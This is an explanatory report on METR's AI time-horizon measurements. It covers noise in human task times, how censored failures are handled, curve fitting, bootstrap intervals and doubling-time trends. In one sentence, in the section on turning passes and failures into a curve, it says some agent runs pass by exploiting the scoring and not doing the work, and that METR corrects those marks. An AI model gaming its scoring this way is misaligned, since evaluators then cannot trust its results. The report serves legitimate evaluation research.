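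The 170 tasks take people anywhere from seconds to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a trading tool to run much faster on a graphics card takes 8 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 9 hours, the length is (2 × 3 × 9)^⅓, or 3.8 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.7.

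Some task lengths were not measured by timing people. Seven machine-learning research tasks have a fixed length of 8 hours, and Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for agents at the average score that people reached in 7 to 9 hours. For another 21 tasks, a researcher estimated the length because nobody had attempted the task or nobody had succeeded. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's estimate for one such task, written by that contributor, rested mainly on the hours a single playtester had reported.

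### How far off a length can be

In March 2026, METR measured the noise in these lengths. It treated each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random lognormal factor, and used tasks that several people had completed to work out how much that factor varies. It measured the noise in the researchers' estimates by comparing them with people's times on the same tasks. It found that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4.

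Both figures follow from the standard deviation of the logarithms, which is 0.78 for a timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. The 1.28 in the formula for P90 also marks off the middle 80%, and averaging n attempts divides the standard deviation by √n:

80% factor = e^(1.28 × standard deviation of logs ÷ √n)

| Basis for the length | SD of logs | Geometric SD | 80% are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
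| One timed success | 0.78 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Three timed successes | 0.45 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| One researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The task with times of 2, 3 and 9 hours therefore has a length of 3.8 hours, with an 80% range of 2.1 to 6.7, or a factor of about 1.8 either way. This precision is roughly typical, since Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful attempts on tasks longer than a minute, about three and a half per timed task. Narrowing the factor to 1.5 would take about six successes per task, and 1.2 would take about 30.

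Task times vary far more between people than cost or token use varies between repeated runs of one agent, for which the earlier cases found a geometric SD of about 1.35 to 1.4. The slowest tenth of people take at least seven times as long as the fastest tenth. The larger spread is unsurprising, since three contractors have different backgrounds, while repeated runs use the same model.

The error figure for METR's time estimates may be too low, because METR could check an estimate only when somebody had completed the task. It relies on estimates most for tasks that nobody has completed, and those are probably harder to judge.

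### What the failed attempts would add

About half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed (272 of 558), and the geometric mean excludes them. A failed attempt is a censored run, so dropping it makes the task look shorter than it is.

If two more people had tried the example task and stopped after 8 hours without finishing, METR's method would still give 3.8 hours. A lognormal fit that counts both as needing more than 8 hours, and keeps METR's spread of 0.78, would give 6.3 hours.

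Even 6.3 hours may be too low. According to the task author's *Notes*, people could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and most attempts effectively ended at eight hours. Those who stopped were therefore probably further from finishing than the fit assumes. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%.

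### Why the longest tasks look too long

Noise has the opposite effect on the tasks at the top of the list. Suppose that 20 tasks all truly take 4 hours, and a researcher estimates each of them with a noise of 1.05. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the longest estimate will be about 28 hours (4 × e^(1.87 × 1.05)). The shortest will be about 34 minutes, so the tasks will seem to differ widely in difficulty because of noise alone.

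Tasks at the top of a list sorted by length are there partly because they are long and partly because somebody overestimated them. The correction is the same weighted average that the job scheduler SLearn used to combine a trial sample with past jobs, applied here to the logarithms of the task's measured length and the group's typical length. Suppose the true lengths centre on 1 hour with a geometric SD of 4. If a researcher estimates a task at 30 hours, the best guess for its true length is about 9 hours. If three people finished it with a geometric mean of 30 hours, the best guess is about 22 hours.

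METR thinks its times for most of its longest tasks are probably too high, which would inflate the time horizons of the strongest agents, though it has good reasons to think that several of these tasks do take 8 hours or more. The problem is worst for tasks whose times METR had to estimate, which tend to be the hardest. Times for hard tasks that a few people managed to finish are biased low instead, because they leave out failed attempts. The recorded gap between these two kinds of task is therefore probably wider than the real one.

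### An outsider's hours

METR compares the people it times to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who starts with little or no knowledge of the project. Such a person spends part of the measured time learning what an insider already knows, such as where things are, how to run the tests and what went wrong last time.

Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR's task lengths therefore overstate how much of an employee's time an agent would save.

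However, the outsider's time is probably the better measure for predicting whether an agent will succeed. In the same experiment, the agents did worse than predicted from the maintainers' times, but about as well as predicted from the contractors' times. Like an outsider, an agent starts without knowing the project.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's task lengths depend on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most of the people timed did attend one of the world's top 100 universities, and less selected people would presumably take longer. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look short relative to the easy ones. Testing this requires data that METR has not released. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, people could also use language models on the fixed eight-hour tasks, so those lengths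 aren't purely human times.

### Tasks too long to time

By spring 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May it added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks are more open-ended and have far longer estimated human times than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

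Timing people on such tasks would be expensive. If half of all attempts fail, getting three successes on a 100-hour task takes about six attempts, or up to 600 hours of paid work. Twenty tasks would take up to 12,000 hours, nearly five times the total for Kwa and colleagues' task set.

Estimates cost less than timing people, but their error in hours grows as tasks get longer. With the noise that METR measured in March, the 80% range around a single estimate of 100 hours runs from 26 to 384 hours. Averaging four independent estimates would narrow it to between 51 and 196 hours. But experts may misjudge a task for the same reason, and averaging doesn't remove an error that they share.

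METR also can't build long tasks out of short ones that people have already timed, because it defines a task as a unit of work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. By this definition, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Someone given the last ten hours of a 100-hour task like this would first have to learn what happened in the previous 90.

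### Inferring human time from which models succeed

Another approach uses the agents' own results to work out how long a task would take a person. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, borrow item response theory from exam scoring, where it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, from who answered what correctly. In BRIDGE, the students are AI models:

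chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The number a, which the method estimates for each task, measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when a is 1, and 88% of the time when a is 2.

Difficulty on this scale has no natural unit, so Liu, Gala and colleagues matched it to METR's 170 human task lengths. A straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 11.5 hours. The estimate requires only a record of which models passed the task, not a human timing or the task's description.

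BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of 2 of the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions that recorded how long the first successful solution took. But the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation between tasks. If both figures were calculated on the logarithms of the times and the errors are lognormal, the tasks must have been fairly similar in length, and predicting the same mid-range time for every task would have put about 80% of them within a factor of 2.

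The test also left out every challenge that no model had solved, because the method can't estimate the length of a task that every model fails. The method may be useful for tasks that are too long to time but that some agents can already do. Even for those tasks, it would have to extend the straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR had no human times to fit it to.

The line is also not straight everywhere. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so within that range a task's difficulty gives almost no information about its human time. Outside that range, the curve is close to a straight line.

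A further weakness is that BRIDGE assigns long human times to tasks that models often fail. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones that take people the same time. BRIDGE would therefore tend to overestimate how long messy tasks take people.

### Asking a model for the human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to read each task and estimate how long an expert would need. On Cybench, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates fell in a narrow range that barely separated the long tasks from the short ones. BRIDGE matched the human labels better.

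Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates with the time developers logged on 1,000 tickets from the issue trackers of open-source projects. The developers had also estimated the time for each ticket in advance. The model saw only each ticket's title and description.

| Estimate by | Correlation of ranks | Correlation of logs |
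|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude was only slightly worse than the developers. That is fair for ranking tickets, but the gap is much larger on the log scale, which matters more for predicting hours. Even after the best possible rescaling, Claude's log correlation of 0.46 narrows the range around a forecast by about 11%, compared with 26% for the developers' 0.67. The developers knew the code and how long similar tickets had taken, so much of their advantage may come from information Claude didn't have.

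Claude's estimates were too long for short tickets and too short for long ones. Some of this is sensible, because a forecaster with weak evidence should keep estimates near the middle. As a result, though, the estimates vary less than real task lengths do. The ten examples slightly improved the log correlation and worsened the ranking, so they didn't clearly help.

Anthropic then used the same kind of estimate on 100,000 conversations with Claude and put the average task at about 1.4 hours of unaided human work. Estimates from differently worded questions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, but consistent estimates can still be wrong, and the check against recorded times covered only software tasks.

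A model that sees the finished work may give better estimates. METR (2026) had GPT-5 read summaries of METR staff's Claude Code sessions, together with the code changes, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same result. On 34 sessions, its estimates were on average within a factor of 2 to 3 of the staff's own, with a log correlation of 0.83. This is an easier test than Anthropic's because it compares the model's estimates with other estimates, not with measured times. Most of GPT-5's estimates were longer than the staff's, likely because the staff specialise in this work and do it faster than a typical engineer, and because the model tended to count a task as successful when the user had given up on it.

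These hours also aren't comparable with METR's task lengths. The prompt asked about an engineer with full knowledge of the project, while the timed contractors had almost none, and in Kwa and colleagues' experiment that difference made work take 5 to 18 times as long. A team that wants to compare its own tasks with a published time horizon should ask the model how long a capable newcomer would take.

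Companies already use estimated human hours in reports on their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the time estimates behind this grouping are as noisy as the ones METR measured, a task that truly takes three hours would land in the group only about a quarter of the time, and many of the tasks in the group would really take less than two hours or more than four. The rise is still informative as long as OpenAI sorted the tasks the same way in both months.

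## METR's time horizons: from task lengths to a success curve and its uncertainty

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by running it on every task in its suite and finding the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. The agent's own speed does not affect the result. The horizons that METR published for most of 2026 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a version of the suite with 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks.

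### From passes and failures to a curve

The agent attempts each task about six to eight times, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR looks for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and corrects their marks. It also checks that the agent had enough tokens, because a run cut off by too low a limit would count as a failure.

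Each task now has a human time and a share of attempts that passed. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to these pairs:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, the agent completes 67% of tasks half as long as h and 33% of tasks twice as long. With a slope of 0.6, the figures are 60% and 40%.

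Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR chooses the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. The fit adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, so an unlikely result has a large effect. A failure lowers the sum by 0.7 where the curve gave a 50% chance of success but by 6.9 where it gave 99.9%, so one failure on a trivial task counts as much as ten near the horizon.

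METR weights each task by 1 ÷ √(family size), so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It fits each model separately, so each has its own h and slope.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. The slope follows from these two figures. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so:

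β = ln 4 ÷ ln(12 hours ÷ 70 minutes) = 1.39 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 0.6

With h and β, the formula gives a success rate for any length:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is shallow. The horizon is about 18 minutes for 90% success, and the formula gives 19 seconds for 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

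Other recent models show a similar gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, and describes the 80% figure as about the same as for older models.

### A constant failure rate

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Success then decays as a radioactive material does, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

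chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The half-life is the model's only parameter for each agent, so the ratios between horizons are the same for every agent. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

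A constant failure rate doesn't fit Opus 4.6, which did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than that rate predicts. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon should have been about a third as long, or 4 hours. It was 70 minutes, about a tenth as long. A constant rate predicts that Opus 4.6 would fail 1.4% of 15-minute tasks, while METR's curve gives 9%. For 30-hour tasks, a constant rate predicts 18% success, while METR's curve gives 37%.

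METR also tried a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter to Ord's curve so that the failure rate can change over the course of a task. With this curve, Opus 4.6's horizons were about 11 hours at 50% success and 68 minutes at 80%. These horizons imply that the failure rate per human minute halves each time the agent gets four times as far into the task.

Repeated attempts at the same task also agree more often than independent attempts would. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed every attempt on a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts on the same task would all agree only about 3% of the time.

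Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If attempts were independent, about 60% of system-task pairs should have had the same result on every attempt, but 83% did. So whether an agent fails depends mostly on the particular task, and much less on mishaps that accumulate over time. Ord's curve could still describe average success over many tasks, but it describes individual tasks poorly.

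This matters for anyone who plans to rerun failed tasks. If GPT-5 passes the mixed third of its tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50%, but after failing a task it has only a 17% chance of passing on the next attempt. This is because most of the tasks it fails are ones it always fails.

### Why the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws 79 families at random with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each chosen family, then draws attempts within each chosen task. It refits the curve to each sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Drawing families first matters because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so ten tasks from one family give less information than ten unrelated ones.

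*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that more of the long tasks have human times that are guesses.

The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, which is 30 hours. To locate a 50% point precisely, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including some that the agent nearly always fails. But Opus 4.6's fitted curve predicts that it would still pass 37% of 30-hour tasks, and it solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a bootstrap sample happens to leave out a few of the long tasks it failed, few failures remain to pull the curve down.

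The shallow slope makes this worse. Suppose a different draw of tasks raises success at 12 hours from 50% to 60% and the slope stays at 0.6. The odds of success at 12 hours are then 1.5, and they must fall to 1 to reach the new 50% point, so the horizon grows by a factor of 1.5^(1/0.6), or about 2. With a slope of 1.2, the same change would lengthen the horizon by only 40%.

Horizons further below the length of the suite's longest tasks have narrower intervals. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies its values from METR's data file, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. When METR first measured that model on the older suite, the upper end was over 20 hours.

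### Choices the interval leaves out

The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from which tasks are in the suite and how the attempts turned out. It treats the shape of the curve and the human times as fixed, though both affect the estimated time horizon.

One choice turned out to be an error. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software added a penalty for steep slopes, a common precaution known as regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. To see why, suppose that the data fix Opus 4.6's success at 4 hours at 66%, and vary only the slope:

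| Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 hours | 55 minutes |
| 0.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes |
| 0.7 | 10.2 hours | 84 minutes |

A flatter success curve gives a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon. For weak models, the 50% horizon gets shorter instead, because their 50% point lies among the short tasks.

Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. Language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a steep curve is penalized heavily for giving those failures a low probability. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

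METR then fitted other curves to the data. Some capped success at 99.5% to allow for careless errors, some had thicker tails, and some had no fixed shape. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the suite has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model. Fithian confirmed that the shared slope predicted better, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

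Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. If some tasks recorded as 10 hours really take 3, an agent will pass more "10-hour" tasks than it should, so the noise flattens the curve too. METR can't remove this noise, so it estimated the effect by adding more. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors about as large as the errors it had measured, refitted the curve 200 times at each noise level, and extended the trend back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. The method is rough, since adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

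The estimates for Opus 4.6 differ much less after this correction than before it:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model (published) | 12.0 h | 70 min | 7.6 h | 76 min |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 h | 96 min | 7.9 h | 90 min |
| Separate slopes, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 77 min | 7.1 h | 85 min |
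| Weibull | 11.2 h | 68 min | 6.8 h | 74 min |

All of these are in the lower part of the published interval. On this evidence, 7 or 8 hours is probably a better single figure for Opus 4.6 than 12. METR gives a wide range for the effect of noise on leading models' 50% horizons, from no reduction to a 60% reduction. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%.

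ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. An error shared by all the timings would have a larger effect. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

### Whether a few tasks decide the result

Critics have argued that METR's headline estimate depends on a handful of tasks. The Decoder, citing a critique by Shashwat Goel, wrote in late 2025 that the test covered only 14 samples. The whole suite had 170 tasks at the time, but 14 is a plausible count of those near the horizons of the models METR was then comparing. Only tasks near the horizon give much information about where it is, because a strong model passes nearly all the short ones.

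METR's own analysis gives the clearest support for this criticism. About 15% of METR's tasks have public descriptions and solutions. When METR removed these tasks, the 50% horizons of most models changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that decrease came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 25% of attempts on average and Opus 4.6 passed 97%.

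This could mean Opus 4.6 had seen the solutions. Anthropic told METR that it did not train on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are genuine, because the RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work. In that case, the 12-hour figure partly reflects how many of the suite's long tasks are optimisation tasks. Both dropping the public tasks and correcting for noise gives 5.2 to 5.6 hours on the four curves in the table, close to the bottom of the published interval.

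METR largely agrees with the critics on this point. It calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, but replies that its intervals already include it. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models METR had measured on the original suite. The new horizons generally lay within the old intervals, though this is a fairly weak check because the intervals are so wide. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours.

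Witkin makes a different objection, that the tasks are unrealistic. A program must be able to score them, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have a lasting cost. METR's original paper also lists these differences from real work. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the tasks more realistic.

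### How fast the horizon is growing

The horizon of the best model has grown exponentially, and METR's calculation doesn't force that result, because release dates play no part in the fit. Using the horizons that Lee lists, the time per doubling works out as follows:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Time per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
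| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Others who fitted the trend to more models also found an acceleration. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026, *METR time horizons* estimated growth of about 10 times a year (a doubling time of about 110 days), compared with about 3 times a year (about 230 days) before 2024.

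The last row of the table is weak evidence by itself. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time since GPT-5 was about 7 months, as slow as the historical trend. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, the doubling time was 6 weeks. Task-length noise also biases the comparison because it inflates the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR found that it had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. Replacing Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate with the corrected 7.6 hours lengthens the doubling time from 3 months to 4.5.

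A trend through many models is much more robust than a comparison of two. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons changed by far more. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. An error distorts the trend only if it grows with task length, as it would if METR's more skilled contractors had tended to take the harder tasks.

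Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in ability, though. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in that range lengthens an agent's horizon a lot. Fithian points out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 was in the 2-to-30-minute range. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Fithian's refitted estimates sometimes fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while those for stronger models change less.

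In 2026, time horizons soon exceeded the length of most tasks in METR's suite. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks Opus 4.6 was at half that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. In May, METR published its warning about horizons above 16 hours with its result for Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives that model an 80% horizon of 4 hours, more than three times that of Opus 4.6.

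Without newer measurements, some people extrapolated from other tests. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model capability to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between the index and time horizons holds beyond the task lengths METR had tested.

In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues extend the tests to harder work and conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new plot. Progress is clearest on tasks that a program can check, such as coding, and the models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.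 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The curve's shape is also a problem for longer tasks. Fithian sees no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between difficulty and log human time to continue past 30 hours, since it could flatten again or become steep. He recommends that any published horizon come with a plot of each task's difficulty for AI against its human time, so that readers can see where a large jump in hours means only a small gain in ability.

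### Other kinds of work

The published horizons cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Fithian cites a METR study of video-understanding tasks and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economic tasks, which both found that human time poorly predicted whether AI succeeded. On such tasks, a fitted curve would be almost flat, and its 50% point would mean little.

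Even within AI research, horizons look much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of agents to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

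Part of this gap may arise because the figures measure different people's time. If the companies' figures are the hours their own experts would need, the 5- to 18-fold difference between the times of METR's contractors and its maintainers would by itself shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold. The rest could arise because real requests are messy. METR reports that agents' success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

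### A 12-hour horizon is not a 12-hour run

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, using human working time as the scale. Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours means that it should pass about half of the tasks in METR's suite that take a skilled newcomer 12 hours, though it may finish them in one hour or in five. The most common misreading is that a time horizon measures how long an agent can work by itself. METR explicitly rejects this reading, and its researcher Thomas Kwa published a note on such misinterpretations in January 2026.

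METR does not publish exact run times, but it says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go instead of step by step and have less to look up. Many also write code faster than people can.

No fixed factor converts human task length into agent time, because tasks of the same human length contain different kinds of work. Suppose an agent thinks and types ten times as fast as a person, and consider two tasks that each take a person 8 hours. If the first is all thinking and typing, the agent needs 48 minutes. If the second includes 3 hours of waiting for a model to train, the agent needs those 3 hours plus 30 minutes for the rest. The agent is 10 times as fast as the person on the first task and 2.3 times as fast on the second, yet both count as 8-hour tasks in the fit.

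The same model also runs at different speeds in different places without any change in capability. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.7 took about seven times as long per task in one set of tests as in another but solved about the same share of tasks, so a time horizon fitted to either set would have been about the same.

METR's "several times faster" also applies only to tasks the agent completes. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail, and a failed run can be much shorter or much longer than a successful one.

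A horizon can still help with planning if the run times come from another source, such as a team's own logs. Suppose a task would take a newcomer 4 hours, and Opus 4.6's horizon implies a 66% chance of completing it. The logs show that runs on similar tasks take 50 minutes when they succeed and 90 when they fail. One attempt then takes an average of 0.66 × 50 + 0.34 × 90 = 64 minutes. If a person has to do the whole task after a failure, that adds an average of 0.34 × 240 = 82 minutes, for a total of about 2.4 hours instead of 4.
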